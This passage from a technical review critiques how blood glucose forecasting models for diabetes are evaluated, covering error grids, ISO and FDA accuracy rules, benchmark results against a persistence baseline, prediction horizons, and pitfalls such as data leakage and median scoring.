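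Forecast errors are also distributed differently from those of meters. The best model in Tan and McBeth's study had 96.8% of its values in zone A and a MARD of 4.1%. By the DTS conversion, a device with that share in zone A should have a MARD of about 7.8%, and a device with a MARD of 4.1% would be expected to have practically all of its values in zone A. A likely explanation is that forecasts are very close while glucose is steady but miss badly when it changes course, so they make more large errors than a meter with the same MARD.

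The clinicians' ratings apply to differences from blood glucose, but Tan and McBeth compared their forecasts with sensor readings. In the DTS data, 88.3% of sensor readings were in zone A when researchers compared them with reference glucose measurements. Tan and McBeth's half-hour forecasts, which were built from sensor readings, had a larger share in zone A. The studies used different sensors and people, but the main reason is surely that the forecasts were compared with the sensor. In the earlier example of a sensor at 78 and blood glucose at 54, a forecast of 78 would match the sensor exactly, but checked against blood it would be in zone D of the Clarke grid and zone B of the consensus grid.

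Some of the risk judgments behind these grids surely carry over to forecasts. Missing a low is worse than falsely warning of one, and a forecast that leads to extra insulin is dangerous for the same reason as a meter reading that does. The ranking of risks may therefore carry over better than the exact zone borders or cutoffs, which matter most when two models differ by a percentage point.

Researchers can survey clinicians again when the clinical question changes. Bond and colleagues warn that the existing grids may not fit newborns, for whom no one has made a grid. For congenital hyperinsulinism, in which the body makes too much insulin, *The hypoglycaemia error grid* describes a survey of specialists at UK centers, modeled on Parkes's. The respondents rated the risk of discrepancies between sensor and fingerstick values, with 63 mg/dL as the threshold for low glucose, and the researchers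 averaged the ratings over 10,000 combinations of the two values. A survey about forecasts would also need to include at least the current reading and the prediction horizon. With 100 possible current readings, that would make a million combinations at each horizon, though clinicians could define ranges, as they did for the surveillance grid, instead of rating each combination.

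## What a high share in zones A and B says about a forecasting model

Forecasting papers often reduce the error grid to one number, the share of forecasts in zones A and B, and commonly call forecasts in these zones "clinically acceptable". For forecasts made half an hour ahead, the share is often above 98%. This measure comes from tests of blood glucose meters, where the pass mark is 99%.

### How a rule for meters became a claim about forecasts

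The 2003 edition of ISO 15197 required 95% of a home meter's readings to be close to the reference value, which meant within 20% at 75 mg/dL and above. The other 5% could be wrong by any amount, and critics objected that this allowed too many large errors.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2013) announced that the next edition would require greater accuracy, especially above 75 mg/dL. ISO kept the 95% rule but narrowed its limits. According to *Performance Requirements for Glucometer Systems*, readings now have to be within 15 mg/dL of reference values below 100 mg/dL and within 15% of those at 100 or above. To limit outliers, ISO added the 99% rule for zones A and B of the consensus grid. Because a meter has to meet both rules, most of its readings are accurate and few of the rest are dangerous.

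Forecasting researchers adopted the grid rule but not the accuracy rule, which most of their models could not meet. In the benchmarks described below, even the best models have only 86 to 88% of their 30-minute forecasts in zone A. Many papers also drop the 99% minimum. Namazi and Shakeri, citing a 2020 paper by Kriventsov and colleagues, describe the resulting convention, which counts forecasts in zones A and B of the consensus grid as clinically acceptable and those in zones C to E as clinically inaccurate, with no minimum share.

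*An Artificial Neural Network-based Predictive Model*, a critical care paper, reports that more than 99% of its model's forecasts were clinically acceptable on the Clarke grid, which never had a pass mark. It concludes that the forecasts "would not lead to inaccurate insulin therapy". But the average error was 10.6% against CGM readings and 15.9% against blood samples taken 135 minutes later. The grid's zone B also includes forecasts that could lead to inaccurate insulin therapy, such as 200 mg/dL at a reading of 100. In the earlier example, the insulin dose for that forecast took glucose down to 20.

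### What FDA requires instead

FDA stated in webinar slides for manufacturers that it does not recognize ISO 15197:2013, and that its own guidances cover matters the standard leaves out, including how well the intended users do with a meter and better performance at low glucose. For home meters, FDA limits outliers by the size of the error, without an error grid. It recommends that 95% of readings be within 15% of the reference value and 99% within 20%.

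FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets accuracy limits for continuous glucose monitors that can send their readings to other devices, such as automated insulin pumps. Manufacturers compare the sensor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood glucose, separately for three ranges. FDA's 2020 guidance on home meters does not apply to continuous monitors.

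| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Small errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| below 70 | over 85% within 15 mg/dL | over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 | over 70% within 15% | over 99% within 40% |
| above 180 | over 80% within 15% | over 99% within 40% |
| all readings | over 87% within 20% | no separate limit |

To allow for chance in the study, the lower 95% confidence bound on the sensor's result must exceed each percentage. Blood glucose may never be above 180 mg/dL when the sensor shows less than 70, or below 70 when the sensor shows more than 180. Such errors are almost exactly those in Clarke's zone E. FDA also limits errors in the trend. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute while it is actually falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in the other direction.

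Because each glucose range is judged separately, many good readings in the normal range can't offset poor accuracy at low glucose. However, the rules sort errors by what the sensor shows. If blood glucose is 60 mg/dL and the sensor shows 100, the error counts in the middle range, where up to 1% of readings may be off by more than 40%. For someone with 70% of readings in that range, this allows about two such errors a day. FDA partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to state how often the sensor's alerts miss a low and how accurate the sensor is below 54 mg/dL. Forecasting papers that report only the combined share in zones A and B include neither figure.

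### The persistence forecast reaches 98.6%

Jeffries and colleagues used the DTS grid to score the eight models in MetaboNet-Bench, and combined zones C, D and E. The table gives their results for 30-minute forecasts. Its last column converts the share in zones C to E into a number of forecasts per day, out of 288.

| Model | A (%) | B (%) | A + B (%) | C to E (%) | C to E per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
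| GluForecast | 87.65 | 11.82 | 99.5 | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| LSTM | 87.44 | 12.03 | 99.5 | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| UniTS | 87.25 | 12.18 | 99.4 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| LightGBM | 86.55 | 12.84 | 99.4 | 0.61 | 1.8 |
| Gluformer | 85.69 | 13.67 | 99.4 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| Ridge | 85.34 | 13.84 | 99.2 | 0.82 | 2.4 |
| Persistence | 80.77 | 17.86 | 98.6 | 1.37 | 3.9 |
| Linear extrapolation | 77.03 | 20.38 | 97.4 | 2.59 | 7.5 |

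A persistence forecast assumes that glucose will stay at its current level, so it gives no warning of any change, yet 98.6% of its predictions fall in zones A and B. The best neural network gets 99.5%. A reader who saw either number alone would probably think the model was safe.

The share of forecasts in zones C to E is 100% minus the share in A and B, but it shows the difference between models more clearly. GluForecast makes about one and a half serious errors a day and persistence about four. Rounding the share in A and B easily hides such differences. "Over 99%" covers both a model with 0.9% of its forecasts in C to E and one with 0.3%, which makes a third as many serious errors.

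The daily counts are averages, and they don't show whether the errors came from separate events. Forecasts come every five minutes, so four serious errors a day may be four separate events or a single sudden fall in glucose that caused errors for 20 minutes. The counts also don't show how many of the errors were missed lows, because Jeffries and colleagues combined the three zones and both directions of error.

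On this benchmark, a pass mark of 99% would separate the trained models from the two untrained ones, but this is partly luck, because ISO chose 99% for a different grid and kind of device. Ridge regression also passes, so the mark doesn't separate a simple weighted sum from the neural networks.

Zone A alone separates the models better, with 80.8% for persistence and 87.65% for GluForecast, but its share closely follows the average error. *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid* gives a conversion by which GluForecast's share corresponds to a MARD of 10.8%, close to its actual 10.76%. The zones also rank the eight models in the same order as RMSE, apart from a tie, so the grid gives no reason to choose a different model at 30 minutes on this dataset.

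With smaller changes, a model's RMSE can still improve while its share in zone A falls. When Jeffries and colleagues added carbohydrate records to an LSTM that had used only glucose, its RMSE improved from 20.59 to 20.46 mg/dL, but its share in zone A fell from 86.92 to 86.34% and its MARD got worse. The carbohydrate records probably reduced the large errors at high glucose, which dominate RMSE, and slightly worsened the forecasts elsewhere.

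### A scale that starts near 90%

The combined share in zones A and B is high even for useless forecasts because the two zones cover so much of the usual glucose range. On the Clarke grid, a program that always forecasts 150 mg/dL lands in A or B whenever the actual reading is between 70 and 240 mg/dL. Someone who just meets the consensus goals spends 4% of the time below 70 and 5% above 250, so the program would score around 90% without using any data about that person. Only scores between 90 and 100% therefore matter, and a difference of one point is large.

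A high share in zones A and B is even weaker evidence that a model is safe when the data contain no extremes. *Conditional Diffusion–Augmented Cascaded Multi-View Attention BiLSTM for Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Estimation* (Mo and He, 2026) estimated current glucose, not future glucose, from light signals that record the pulse. In tests on 67 recordings from 23 volunteers, whose diabetes status the dataset does not give, 100% of the estimates were in Clarke zones A and B. The reference values ranged from 88 to 183 mg/dL, so the network had no low (below 70) to miss, and a constant guess of 120 mg/dL would also have scored 100%. The 97% share in zone A is better evidence, because a constant guess would have scored much lower if the readings were spread over that range.

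### Zone D tells the simple models apart

Wolff and colleagues published a Clarke table for the seven simple models in their 30-minute benchmark, for which they also reported temporal gain and the geometric mean. All seven had 0.0% of their predictions in zone E.

| Model | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | D (%) | A + B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 82.0 | 16.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 98.5 |
| Linear extrapolation | 79.0 | 19.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 98.7 |
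| Autoregressive | 85.8 | 12.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 98.6 |
| Physiological model adapted from Loop | 81.7 | 17.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 99.0 |
| Single-layer neural network | 83.6 | 14.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 98.5 |
| Linear support vector regression | 86.0 | 12.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 98.9 |
| Two-layer neural network | 83.8 | 14.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 98.6 |

All seven sums of the shares in zones A and B lie between 98.5 and 99.0%, and the single-layer neural network ties with persistence. The share in zone D, which holds missed lows and missed highs, varies far more. It is 0.6% for linear extrapolation, or about two forecasts a day, and 1.4% for persistence, or about four. Ranking the models by their share in D gives the same order as the geometric mean, the measure of event prediction, except for a three-way tie in D where the geometric mean differs by 0.01. The grid therefore contains information about missed events that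 is lost when the shares in A and B are added together.

Like the geometric mean, the share of forecasts in zone D is barely affected by false lows, because the Clarke grid classifies most of them as benign or even accurate. Linear extrapolation's small share in zone D therefore makes it look better than it is.

The two benchmarks also gave opposite results for linear extrapolation. It had nearly twice as many forecasts in zones C to E as persistence on the DTS grid (2.59% against 1.37%), but fewer on the Clarke grid (1.2% against 1.5%). The comparison is rough because the test sets came from different parts of MetaboNet, but linear extrapolation had a much worse RMSE than persistence in both. One likely reason for the difference is that Clarke's zone B allows large overshoots. Whether linear extrapolation is judged safer than persistence can therefore depend on the grid.

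### The patients can matter more than the model

Namazi and Shakeri scored 60-minute forecasts on the consensus grid in four groups of people, each from a clinical trial of automated insulin delivery. They trained seven models separately for each group and compared them with persistence.

| Trial | Ages | People in test set | Persistence: RMSE (mg/dL) | Persistence: C to E (%) | Trained models: C to E (%) |
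|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 | 14–71 | 24 | 27.9 | 0.96 | 0.60–0.84 |
| DCLP5 | 6–13 | 20 | 37.9 | 2.69 | 2.25–2.93 |
| PEDAP | 2–5 | 21 | 37.7 | 3.03 | 2.04–3.03 |
| IOBP2 | 6–79 | 67 | 31.2 | 1.78 | 1.06–1.70 |

In DCLP3, the persistence forecast, which repeats the last reading as the prediction for an hour later, has 99.04% of its values in zones A and B. It would therefore meet ISO's 99% grid rule for meters, though it would surely fail the accuracy rule. No model reaches 99% in the other three trials, and the best model for the children in DCLP5 gets 97.75%. A paper could therefore call almost any model clinically acceptable by testing it only on the DCLP3 group, but could not say the same of a much better model tested on young children.

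In DCLP5, two trained models had a lower RMSE than persistence but a higher share of serious errors (zones C to E). ARIMAX, a classical statistical model that uses past glucose and insulin, had an RMSE of 34.8 mg/dL and 2.93% of its forecasts in C to E. Glimmer\*, a neural network trained with a loss function designed for glucose, had 32.8 mg/dL and 2.74%. Persistence had 37.9 mg/dL and 2.69%. With only 20 children in the test set, the confidence intervals for the C to E shares overlap heavily, so we can't conclude that these models are more dangerous than persistence. But lowering RMSE by 3 to 5 mg/dL need not measurably reduce serious errors.

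The model with the lowest RMSE did not have the smallest share in zones C to E in any of the four trials. In IOBP2, for example, Glimmer\* had the highest RMSE of the seven trained models (27.9 mg/dL) but the smallest share in C to E (1.06%). Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. In MetaboNet-Bench, the models ranked in the same order by RMSE and by zone, but its forecasts were for 30 minutes and its test set was far larger.

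### A forecast that passes and misses four lows in five

Isaac and Patel (2026), in *SSMCGM-Stream*, provide the clearest test of the combined share in zones A and B, because they report every zone and how many lows the model detected. Their network keeps a running summary of a person's history and updates it with each new reading, so it can run on a small device. They trained it on data from a study of exercise in type 1 diabetes and tested it on 73 people who were not in the training data. Half an hour ahead, 98.2% of the forecasts were in zones A and B of the Clarke grid, and 99.3% were in zones A and B of the consensus grid. The consensus figure would meet ISO's 99% rule.

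For each future moment, the network forecasts a median and a low-to-high range that should contain the glucose value about 80% of the time. The grids score the median. An alarm that sounded whenever the median forecast was below 70 mg/dL would detect 19% of low readings 30 minutes ahead and 3% 60 minutes ahead. The section on squared error explains why the median stays near common values when the future is uncertain.

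Isaac and Patel's headline figure for detection is much better. The model detects 73.5% of lows at 95% specificity, so it wrongly flags 5% of the moments that do not lead to a low. But that figure comes from the low estimate, which Isaac and Patel did not score on the error grids. A reader who sees "98.2% in zones A and B" and "73.5% sensitivity" side by side might wrongly assume they describe the same forecast.

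People in the study spent about 3% of the time below 70 mg/dL. If the median forecast misses 81% of those readings, missed lows make up roughly 2 to 2.5% of all forecasts. But only 0.75% of all forecasts fall in zones C to E of the consensus grid, so more than half of the missed lows must be in zones A or B, where they count as clinically acceptable.

A model can miss lows and still have a high share of its forecasts in zones A and B, partly because the consensus grid is lenient near 70 mg/dL and partly because lows are rare. If a person meets the consensus goal of spending less than 1% of the time below 54 mg/dL, a model could miss every reading that low and still have 99% of its forecasts in zones A and B.

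Zone A of the Clarke grid contains every forecast within 20% of the reading, so its share can also be compared with FDA's rules for sensors. Isaac and Patel's model had 86.06% of its forecasts in zone A, so at most that share was within 20%. FDA requires more than 87% of a sensor's readings to be within 20% of the blood value. The model fell short of this even though it had an easier test, because its forecasts were compared with sensor readings and not blood. A forecast shouldn't be expected to be as accurate as a measurement, but this shortfall makes it odd to call the model acceptable by the Clarke grid, a standard borrowed from measuring devices.

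### Do the zones track changes in treatment?

Researchers at a New York hospital compared the zones with estimated changes in treatment for nine patients in neurological intensive care. They forecast glucose with physiological equations rather than deep learning. They excluded people with type 1 diabetes because the equations assume that the body still makes insulin.

The hospital had a written guideline that set the rate of an insulin infusion from each new glucose value and the current rate. The researchers applied the guideline twice for each patient, once with the measured values and once with the forecasts, and recorded the largest difference in the insulin rate. They also noted whether the forecasts would have led staff to give emergency glucose, stop the insulin or call a doctor when the measurements would not. They then compared these differences in care with RMSE and with the average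 consensus zone, scoring the zones from 0 for A to 4 for E.

The average zone was closely related to RMSE, but the differences in care were only moderately related to either. One patient's forecasts had an RMSE of 76 mg/dL and changed the insulin rate by at most 4 units per hour, while another's had an RMSE of 31 mg/dL and changed it by up to 4.5 units. The average zone was twice as high for the first patient, so it gave the same misleading impression as RMSE that the first patient's forecasts changed care more.

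Part of the mismatch arises because the largest difference in dose depends on one moment, while RMSE and the average zone depend on all of them. An average cannot be expected to predict an extreme well. Nine patients on hospital infusions are also a poor guide to people with type 1 diabetes at home, and the researchers had no outcomes to check their estimates against. Still, the method suits forecasts better than error grids do because it uses the dosing rule that would act on the forecast. The same errors could have different consequences under a different rule.

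### What the zones show that averages hide

The error grid is still useful. In Wolff and colleagues' benchmark, the physiological model had an RMSE of 26 mg/dL, slightly worse than persistence at 25, so judged by RMSE alone it would seem to have no value. But it had half as many forecasts in zone D of the Clarke grid as persistence did, 0.7% against 1.4%. Test data leaked into the model's parameters, which may have inflated this advantage.

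A grid also keeps a rare, gross error separate from ordinary ones. Nine perfect forecasts can mask a missed low in RMSE, but the missed low still falls in zone D on the grid. To show such errors, a paper has to report each zone, preferably with the persistence forecast's results alongside and a separate count for readings below 70 mg/dL. *The surveillance error grid* also helps, because its graded scores measure risk more precisely than the Clarke and consensus zones, especially when the risk is low, as it is for most forecasts in zone B.

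Papers should report zone percentages to more decimal places than they usually do. Wolff and colleagues tested about 10.7 million forecasts per model and report 0.0% in zone E for all seven models. Up to about 5,300 of a model's forecasts could be in zone E and still round to 0.0%. That is one in 2,000, or about one a week for each user, and such an error might lead someone with low glucose to take insulin. The FDA allows no errors of this kind in a glucose sensor's clinical study.

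## Comparing models at different prediction horizons

At noon a person's sensor shows 120 mg/dL, and their glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL per minute. The persistence forecast is 120 at every horizon. If the fall continues, the forecast gets worse by 1 mg/dL every minute:

| Time | Horizon (minutes) | Reading | Forecast | Error | Clarke zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | 15 | 105 | 120 | +15 | A |
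| 12:30 | 30 | 90 | 120 | +30 | B |
| 12:45 | 45 | 75 | 120 | +45 | B |
| 13:00 | 60 | 60 | 120 | +60 | D |

The forecast stays in zone A for the first 20 minutes and enters zone D after 50 minutes, when glucose falls to 70 mg/dL. It counts as a benign error if scored at 30 minutes but as a missed low if scored at 60.

### Meals, exercise and doses still to come

Linear extrapolation gets every row of the table right, as long as the fall continues. But people who see their glucose falling often eat. Say that half the people in this situation eat at 12:10, and their glucose is 100 mg/dL at 12:30 and 110 at 13:00. The other half don't eat, and their glucose is 90 at 12:30 and 60 at 13:00. At noon nobody can tell the two groups apart, so a model trained on squared error forecasts the average of both, which is 95 for 12:30 and 85 for 13:00. For both groups, the forecast is off by 5 mg/dL at 30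 minutes and by 25 at 60 minutes.

Forecasts are more uncertain at longer horizons because the person has more time to eat, exercise or take insulin after the forecast is made. Someone who eats five times in 16 waking hours has about a 16% chance of starting a meal or snack within the next 30 minutes, 31% within the next hour, and over 60% within the next two hours.

Insulin and meal records already contain some of the information needed to predict glucose over the next hour. A bolus taken at 11:45 lowers glucose most strongly at around 13:00, so a model that has learned this should gain more from insulin records at a 60-minute horizon than at a 30-minute one. Jeffries and colleagues found that insulin and carbohydrate records helped most shortly after meals and, to a lesser extent, after doses taken to correct high glucose. Carbohydrate records were slightly more useful than insulin records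 after meals, and insulin records were much more useful after correction doses. They averaged these results over all horizons, so the results don't show how much the benefit grows with the horizon.

For persistence, a formula describes the growth of the error:

E[(g(t+h) − g(t))²] = 2σ² (1 − ρ(h))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the readings, and ρ(h) is the correlation between readings h minutes apart. At five minutes ρ is close to 1, so the error is small. As ρ falls toward 0, the RMSE levels off at √2 × σ, which is about 85 mg/dL if σ is 60. People with steady glucose have a small σ, so their glucose is easier to forecast at every horizon. Sun and colleagues found that the RMSE of persistence rose from 23.4 mg/dL at 30 minutes to 46.1 at 90 on AZT1D, a dataset from people with type 1 diabetes. On a second dataset, it rose only from 16.9 to 25.5.

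### MetaboNet-Bench from 5 to 60 minutes

Jeffries and colleagues scored their eight models on the same readings at twelve horizons. The table gives the RMSE in mg/dL at seven of them.

| Model | 5 min | 10 min | 15 min | 20 min | 30 min | 45 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GluForecast | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 27.4 | 33.2 |
| LSTM | 4.3 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 13.9 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
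| UniTS | 4.0 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 14.1 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 34.1 |
| LightGBM | 3.7 | 7.2 | 10.9 | 14.5 | 20.8 | 28.6 | 34.5 |
| Gluformer | 5.3 | 8.2 | 11.9 | 15.4 | 22.0 | 29.9 | 36.4 |
| Ridge | 3.9 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 22.0 | 30.3 | 36.5 |
| Persistence | 5.7 | 10.6 | 15.1 | 19.2 | 26.3 | 34.8 | 41.5 |
| Linear extrapolation | 4.7 | 9.5 | 14.7 | 20.0 | 30.6 | 46.1 | 60.9 |

Linear extrapolation has a lower error than persistence up to 15 minutes and a higher error from 20 minutes on. At 60 minutes its error is almost 50% higher, because few trends last an hour. It beats Gluformer at five minutes and comes close to the LSTM, but at 15 minutes its error is 14.7 mg/dL, while the trained models have errors of 10.4 to 11.9. Jeffries and colleagues' results therefore only partly support their description of it as comparable with more complex models up to 15 minutes.

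All the errors grow with the horizon, so it is hard to see from the table where a model is useful. Its skill relative to persistence makes this clearer:

skill = 1 − (RMSE of the model / RMSE of persistence)

A skill of 0 means the model is no better than repeating the last reading, and a negative skill means it is worse.

| Model | 5 min | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GluForecast | 37% | 31% | 24% | 20% |
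| Ridge | 33% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| Linear extrapolation | 18% | 3% | −16% | −47% |

GluForecast's error is lower than that of persistence by 2.1 mg/dL at five minutes and 8.4 mg/dL at 60 minutes, but this reduction shrinks as a share of the error. Ridge regression, a simple weighted sum, achieves 87% of the reduction at five minutes and 61% at 60. Neural networks therefore improve on ridge regression most at the longer horizons, where all forecasts are least accurate.

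### Studies with their own data

Most papers report a new model on one dataset, usually at one to four horizons. In a typical example, *A personalized multitasking framework for real-time prediction of blood glucose levels*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) sorted the people in OhioT1DM by sex and age and trained five versions of a recurrent network. The average RMSE was 16.9 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 28.9 at 60. Both are lower than GluForecast's errors on MetaboNet-Bench, but OhioT1DM has only a dozen people, so the difference may come from the data.

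Neumann, Zghal and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven personalized approach to predict blood glucose levels*, used four weeks of records from 79 adults with insulin pumps in T1DEXI, a study of exercise at home. For each person they compared eight models: two kinds of decision-tree model, and three neural networks, each trained in two ways, either on that person's data alone or on everyone's data and then further on that person's. With the best model chosen for each person, the median RMSE was 6.99 mg/dL at 10 minutes and 16.85 mg/dL at 30 minutes.

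Ten minutes is too short for a warning, since sugar takes about 15 minutes to work. At 30 minutes, the error varied widely around the median, from 10.5 mg/dL for the person whose glucose was easiest to forecast to 32.3 for the hardest, and Neumann and colleagues found no straightforward explanation for the difference. Exercise made forecasting harder. The average RMSE was 17.7 mg/dL overall and 21.3 during aerobic exercise. It was 16.5 during resistance training but rose to 19.5 in the two hours afterwards.

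Picking the best of eight models for each person also overstates the performance a user could expect, unless the user knows in advance which model will perform best. A model that fits a person's past data may also work less well on their future data. Villalonga (2026), in *Group-Based Blood Glucose Forecasting in Type 1 Diabetes*, trained LSTMs to forecast 60 and 120 minutes ahead using everyone's data, one person's data, or data from a group of people with similar glucose patterns. For people with well-controlled glucose, the personal models failed to predict severe lows because those people's own records contained none. The group models' training data included such lows from other people, and these models matched or beat the personal models in 75% of cases.

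### Over 96% in the safe zones at two hours

In 2025, Xiong, Yang and colleagues reported much stronger results at long horizons in *Exploring the potential of deep learning models integrating transformer and LSTM*. They used records from 13 pump users at a hospital in Yunnan, China.

| Horizon | RMSE (mg/dL) | Clarke zones A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10.2 | 99.6% |
| 60 minutes | 10.6 | 99.0% |
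| 90 minutes | 13.5 | 97.6% |
| 120 minutes | 14.0 | 96.4% |

They conclude that the model is clinically feasible but give no result for persistence, which repeats the last reading, in these patients. The closest comparisons come from other datasets. At 30 minutes, persistence had 98.5% of its forecasts in Clarke zones A and B in the benchmark by Wolff and colleagues. At 60 minutes, it had between 97.0 and 99.0% in zones A and B of the consensus grid in the four trials that Namazi and Shakeri used. The model's 99.0% at 60 minutes is therefore about what persistence achieves in people whose glucose is easy to forecast, although the grids differ. There is no such comparison for the 96.4% at 120 minutes, but even a constant forecast of 150 mg/dL would get around 90% for someone who just meets the consensus goals.

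The RMSE can't be explained in the same way, because it is far below anything that persistence achieves. At 60 minutes, persistence had an RMSE between 23 and 43 mg/dL on every dataset for which this report has so far given a figure. There are other reasons for doubt. Between 30 and 60 minutes, GluForecast's error rose by two-thirds, but the error of Xiong and colleagues' model rose by only 5%, and for four of the 13 patients it fell. The patient with the most variable glucose (a standard deviation of 86 mg/dL) had the lowest 30-minute error, 4.0 mg/dL, which GluForecast matches only about five minutes ahead.

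Gluformer also did well on these patients, with a 60-minute error of 10.4 mg/dL, compared with 36.4 mg/dL on MetaboNet-Bench. The low errors therefore probably come from the data or the test, not from the new model.

One possible cause is leakage. Xiong and colleagues cut the recordings into overlapping windows, each starting one step after the last, and then split the windows 8:2 into training and test sets. They do not say whether they split them at random or by time. A random split would leave near-copies of most test windows in the training set. The horizons are also uncertain, because the list of model settings gives them as 6, 12, 15 and 16 steps. At five minutes per step, the last two would be 75 and 80 minutes, not 90 and 120. The list may be wrong, but the two-hour result is too doubtful to be evidence that forecasts are safe at that range.

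### What makes two scores incomparable

Errors from two sound studies may not be comparable, most obviously because the studies may have tested different people, even when they use the same dataset. Xiong and colleagues list errors of 18.9, 19.3 and 20.2 mg/dL that three teams reported for 30-minute forecasts on OhioT1DM. But published descriptions of that dataset differ on whether it includes twelve, six or five people, so the teams may not have tested on the same ones.

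Researchers also average over people in different ways. Neumann and colleagues report the mean and median of the per-person RMSEs, while Jeffries and colleagues pool all the readings. The mean of the per-person RMSEs is lower than the pooled RMSE unless everyone has the same error. For example, the easiest and hardest people to forecast in Neumann and colleagues' study had RMSEs of 10.5 and 32.3 mg/dL. If those two people had equally many readings, their mean RMSE would be 21.4 mg/dL and their pooled RMSE would be 24.0 mg/dL.

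A "one-hour error" averaged over all twelve steps is much lower than the error at the sixtieth minute, because the early steps are easy to predict. GluForecast has an RMSE of 33.2 mg/dL at the sixtieth minute and 22.2 over the whole hour, compared with 41.5 and 28.5 for persistence. Comparing persistence's whole-hour error with GluForecast's sixtieth-minute error would therefore make persistence look better.

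Smoothing can make the test easier. Xiong and colleagues smoothed the glucose readings with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each reading with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors. With their setting, the smoothed noon value gets about 40% of its weight from the noon reading and 30% from later readings, so future values leak into the inputs. Smoothing also flattens the values the model must predict. If the readings are steady at 80 mg/dL apart from a single dip to 68, the smoothed dip is at 75, and the test no longer includes the low. Xiong and colleagues warn that too much smoothing can remove lows and highs.

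Values filled in for missing glucose readings are also easy to predict. *GlucoBench* (Sergazinov, Chun and colleagues, 2024) filled gaps of up to 30 or 45 minutes, depending on the dataset.

The inputs can differ too. Sergazinov and colleagues separate inputs whose future values are known, such as the time of day, from those whose future values are not, such as heart rate. A meal that hasn't happened yet belongs to the second kind, unless the person announces it. If a researcher testing on old recordings gave the model the 12:10 snack for a forecast made at noon, the model's error at 13:00 in the example with the two groups would fall from 25 mg/dL to zero.

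A forecast that uses a future snack as input can still be useful, since it predicts what glucose will be if the person eats that snack, but it should not be ranked against a forecast made without that information. The formula that Xiong and colleagues give for their model's input also includes future time steps. This is probably a misprint, because the input size they state is too small to include them.

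### One-hour errors near 15 mg/dL

Jeffries and colleagues quote one-hour RMSEs of 15.4 mg/dL for Gluformer and about 15.9 mg/dL for CGM-LSM. In their own benchmark, GluForecast's RMSE already reaches 15.9 mg/dL at a horizon of about 23 minutes.

The scoring explains much of the gap for Gluformer. Sergazinov and colleagues compute an RMSE for each test window over the twelve steps of the hour, then take the median over all windows. They note that the Gluformer paper also used the median. Averaging over the hour alone lowers Gluformer's measured error on MetaboNet-Bench by a third. Taking the median can hide the largest errors, which matter most for safety. For example, if five windows have errors of 5, 8, 12, 25 and 50 mg/dL, the median is 12, but the RMSE over all five is 25.9. If the worst error were 150 instead of 50, the median would still be 12.

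An error of 15 mg/dL is ordinary when scored this way. In GlucoBench, plain linear regression had a one-hour error of 13.6 mg/dL on a dataset of 192 people with type 1 diabetes and 12.1 mg/dL on a dataset of seven. Gluformer's error of 15.4 mg/dL comes from different data, so it could be good or poor, but it isn't evidence that the model predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead to within 15 mg/dL.

CGM-LSM's error of 15.9 mg/dL is more plausibly an average over the hour than the error at the sixtieth minute. Otherwise, CGM-LSM would be more accurate an hour ahead than the 2024 multitask model is half an hour ahead on the same dataset, OhioT1DM, where the multitask model's error was 16.9 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 28.9 at 60. But averaging may not fully explain the difference. If the multitask model's error grew in the same proportions as GluForecast's, its average over the hour would be about 19.3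 mg/dL. So either CGM-LSM is clearly better than that model or its score was calculated differently in some other way, such as by taking a median. Until that is settled, the 15.9 can't be fairly compared with an error at the sixtieth minute.

### The field as a whole

*Systematic Review on Deep Learning Algorithms for Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Calzavara, Prendin and colleagues, 2026) covers deep-learning forecasts for type 1 diabetes. As Wolff and colleagues summarize it, comparing results across datasets and ways of preparing the data remains a key problem, and nearly half of the studies used OhioT1DM. That dataset has about 0.1% as many days of data as the public part of MetaboNet. Much of what the literature reports about accuracy at each horizon therefore comes from the same few people's data.

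A meta-analysis from November 2026 shows what happens when researchers pool errors from different papers anyway. Yang, Abudukeremu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models for Glycemic Prediction*, found 270 studies that predicted glucose or glycemic events in any type of diabetes. Only 19 reported enough detail to pool. In mg/dL, the average RMSE was:

| Horizon (minutes) | Pooled RMSE | Number of estimates |
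|---|---|---|
| up to 15 | 15.1 | 3 |
| 16 to 30 | 20.0 | 30 |
| 31 to 45 | 13.0 | 3 |
| 46 to 60 | 20.7 | 15 |
| over 60 | 26.6 | 3 |

The papers used different people and tests, and these differences hide the effect of the prediction horizon. In the grouped estimates, error is lower at 40 minutes than at 10 minutes, and it rises by less than 1 mg/dL when the horizon doubles from 30 to 60 minutes. The groups with three estimates are too small to mean much, but error also barely grows between the two larger groups.

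Yang and colleagues then compared horizons only within the same paper, which holds most of those differences fixed. In this comparison, RMSE rose by 8.7 mg/dL for each additional 30 minutes. The estimate is based on eight papers, several of which used OhioT1DM. Without those papers, the increase was 3.8 mg/dL, with a confidence interval that included zero. On MetaboNet-Bench, where only the horizon changes, GluForecast's error rises by 13.2 mg/dL between 30 and 60 minutes.

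Yang and colleagues also rated the risk of bias in the papers they pooled as high in 24 of 28 assessments. Of the studies they could judge, only 10 of 251 had tested a model on people from outside the original source, and 2 of 270 had tested one prospectively.

### A fair comparison

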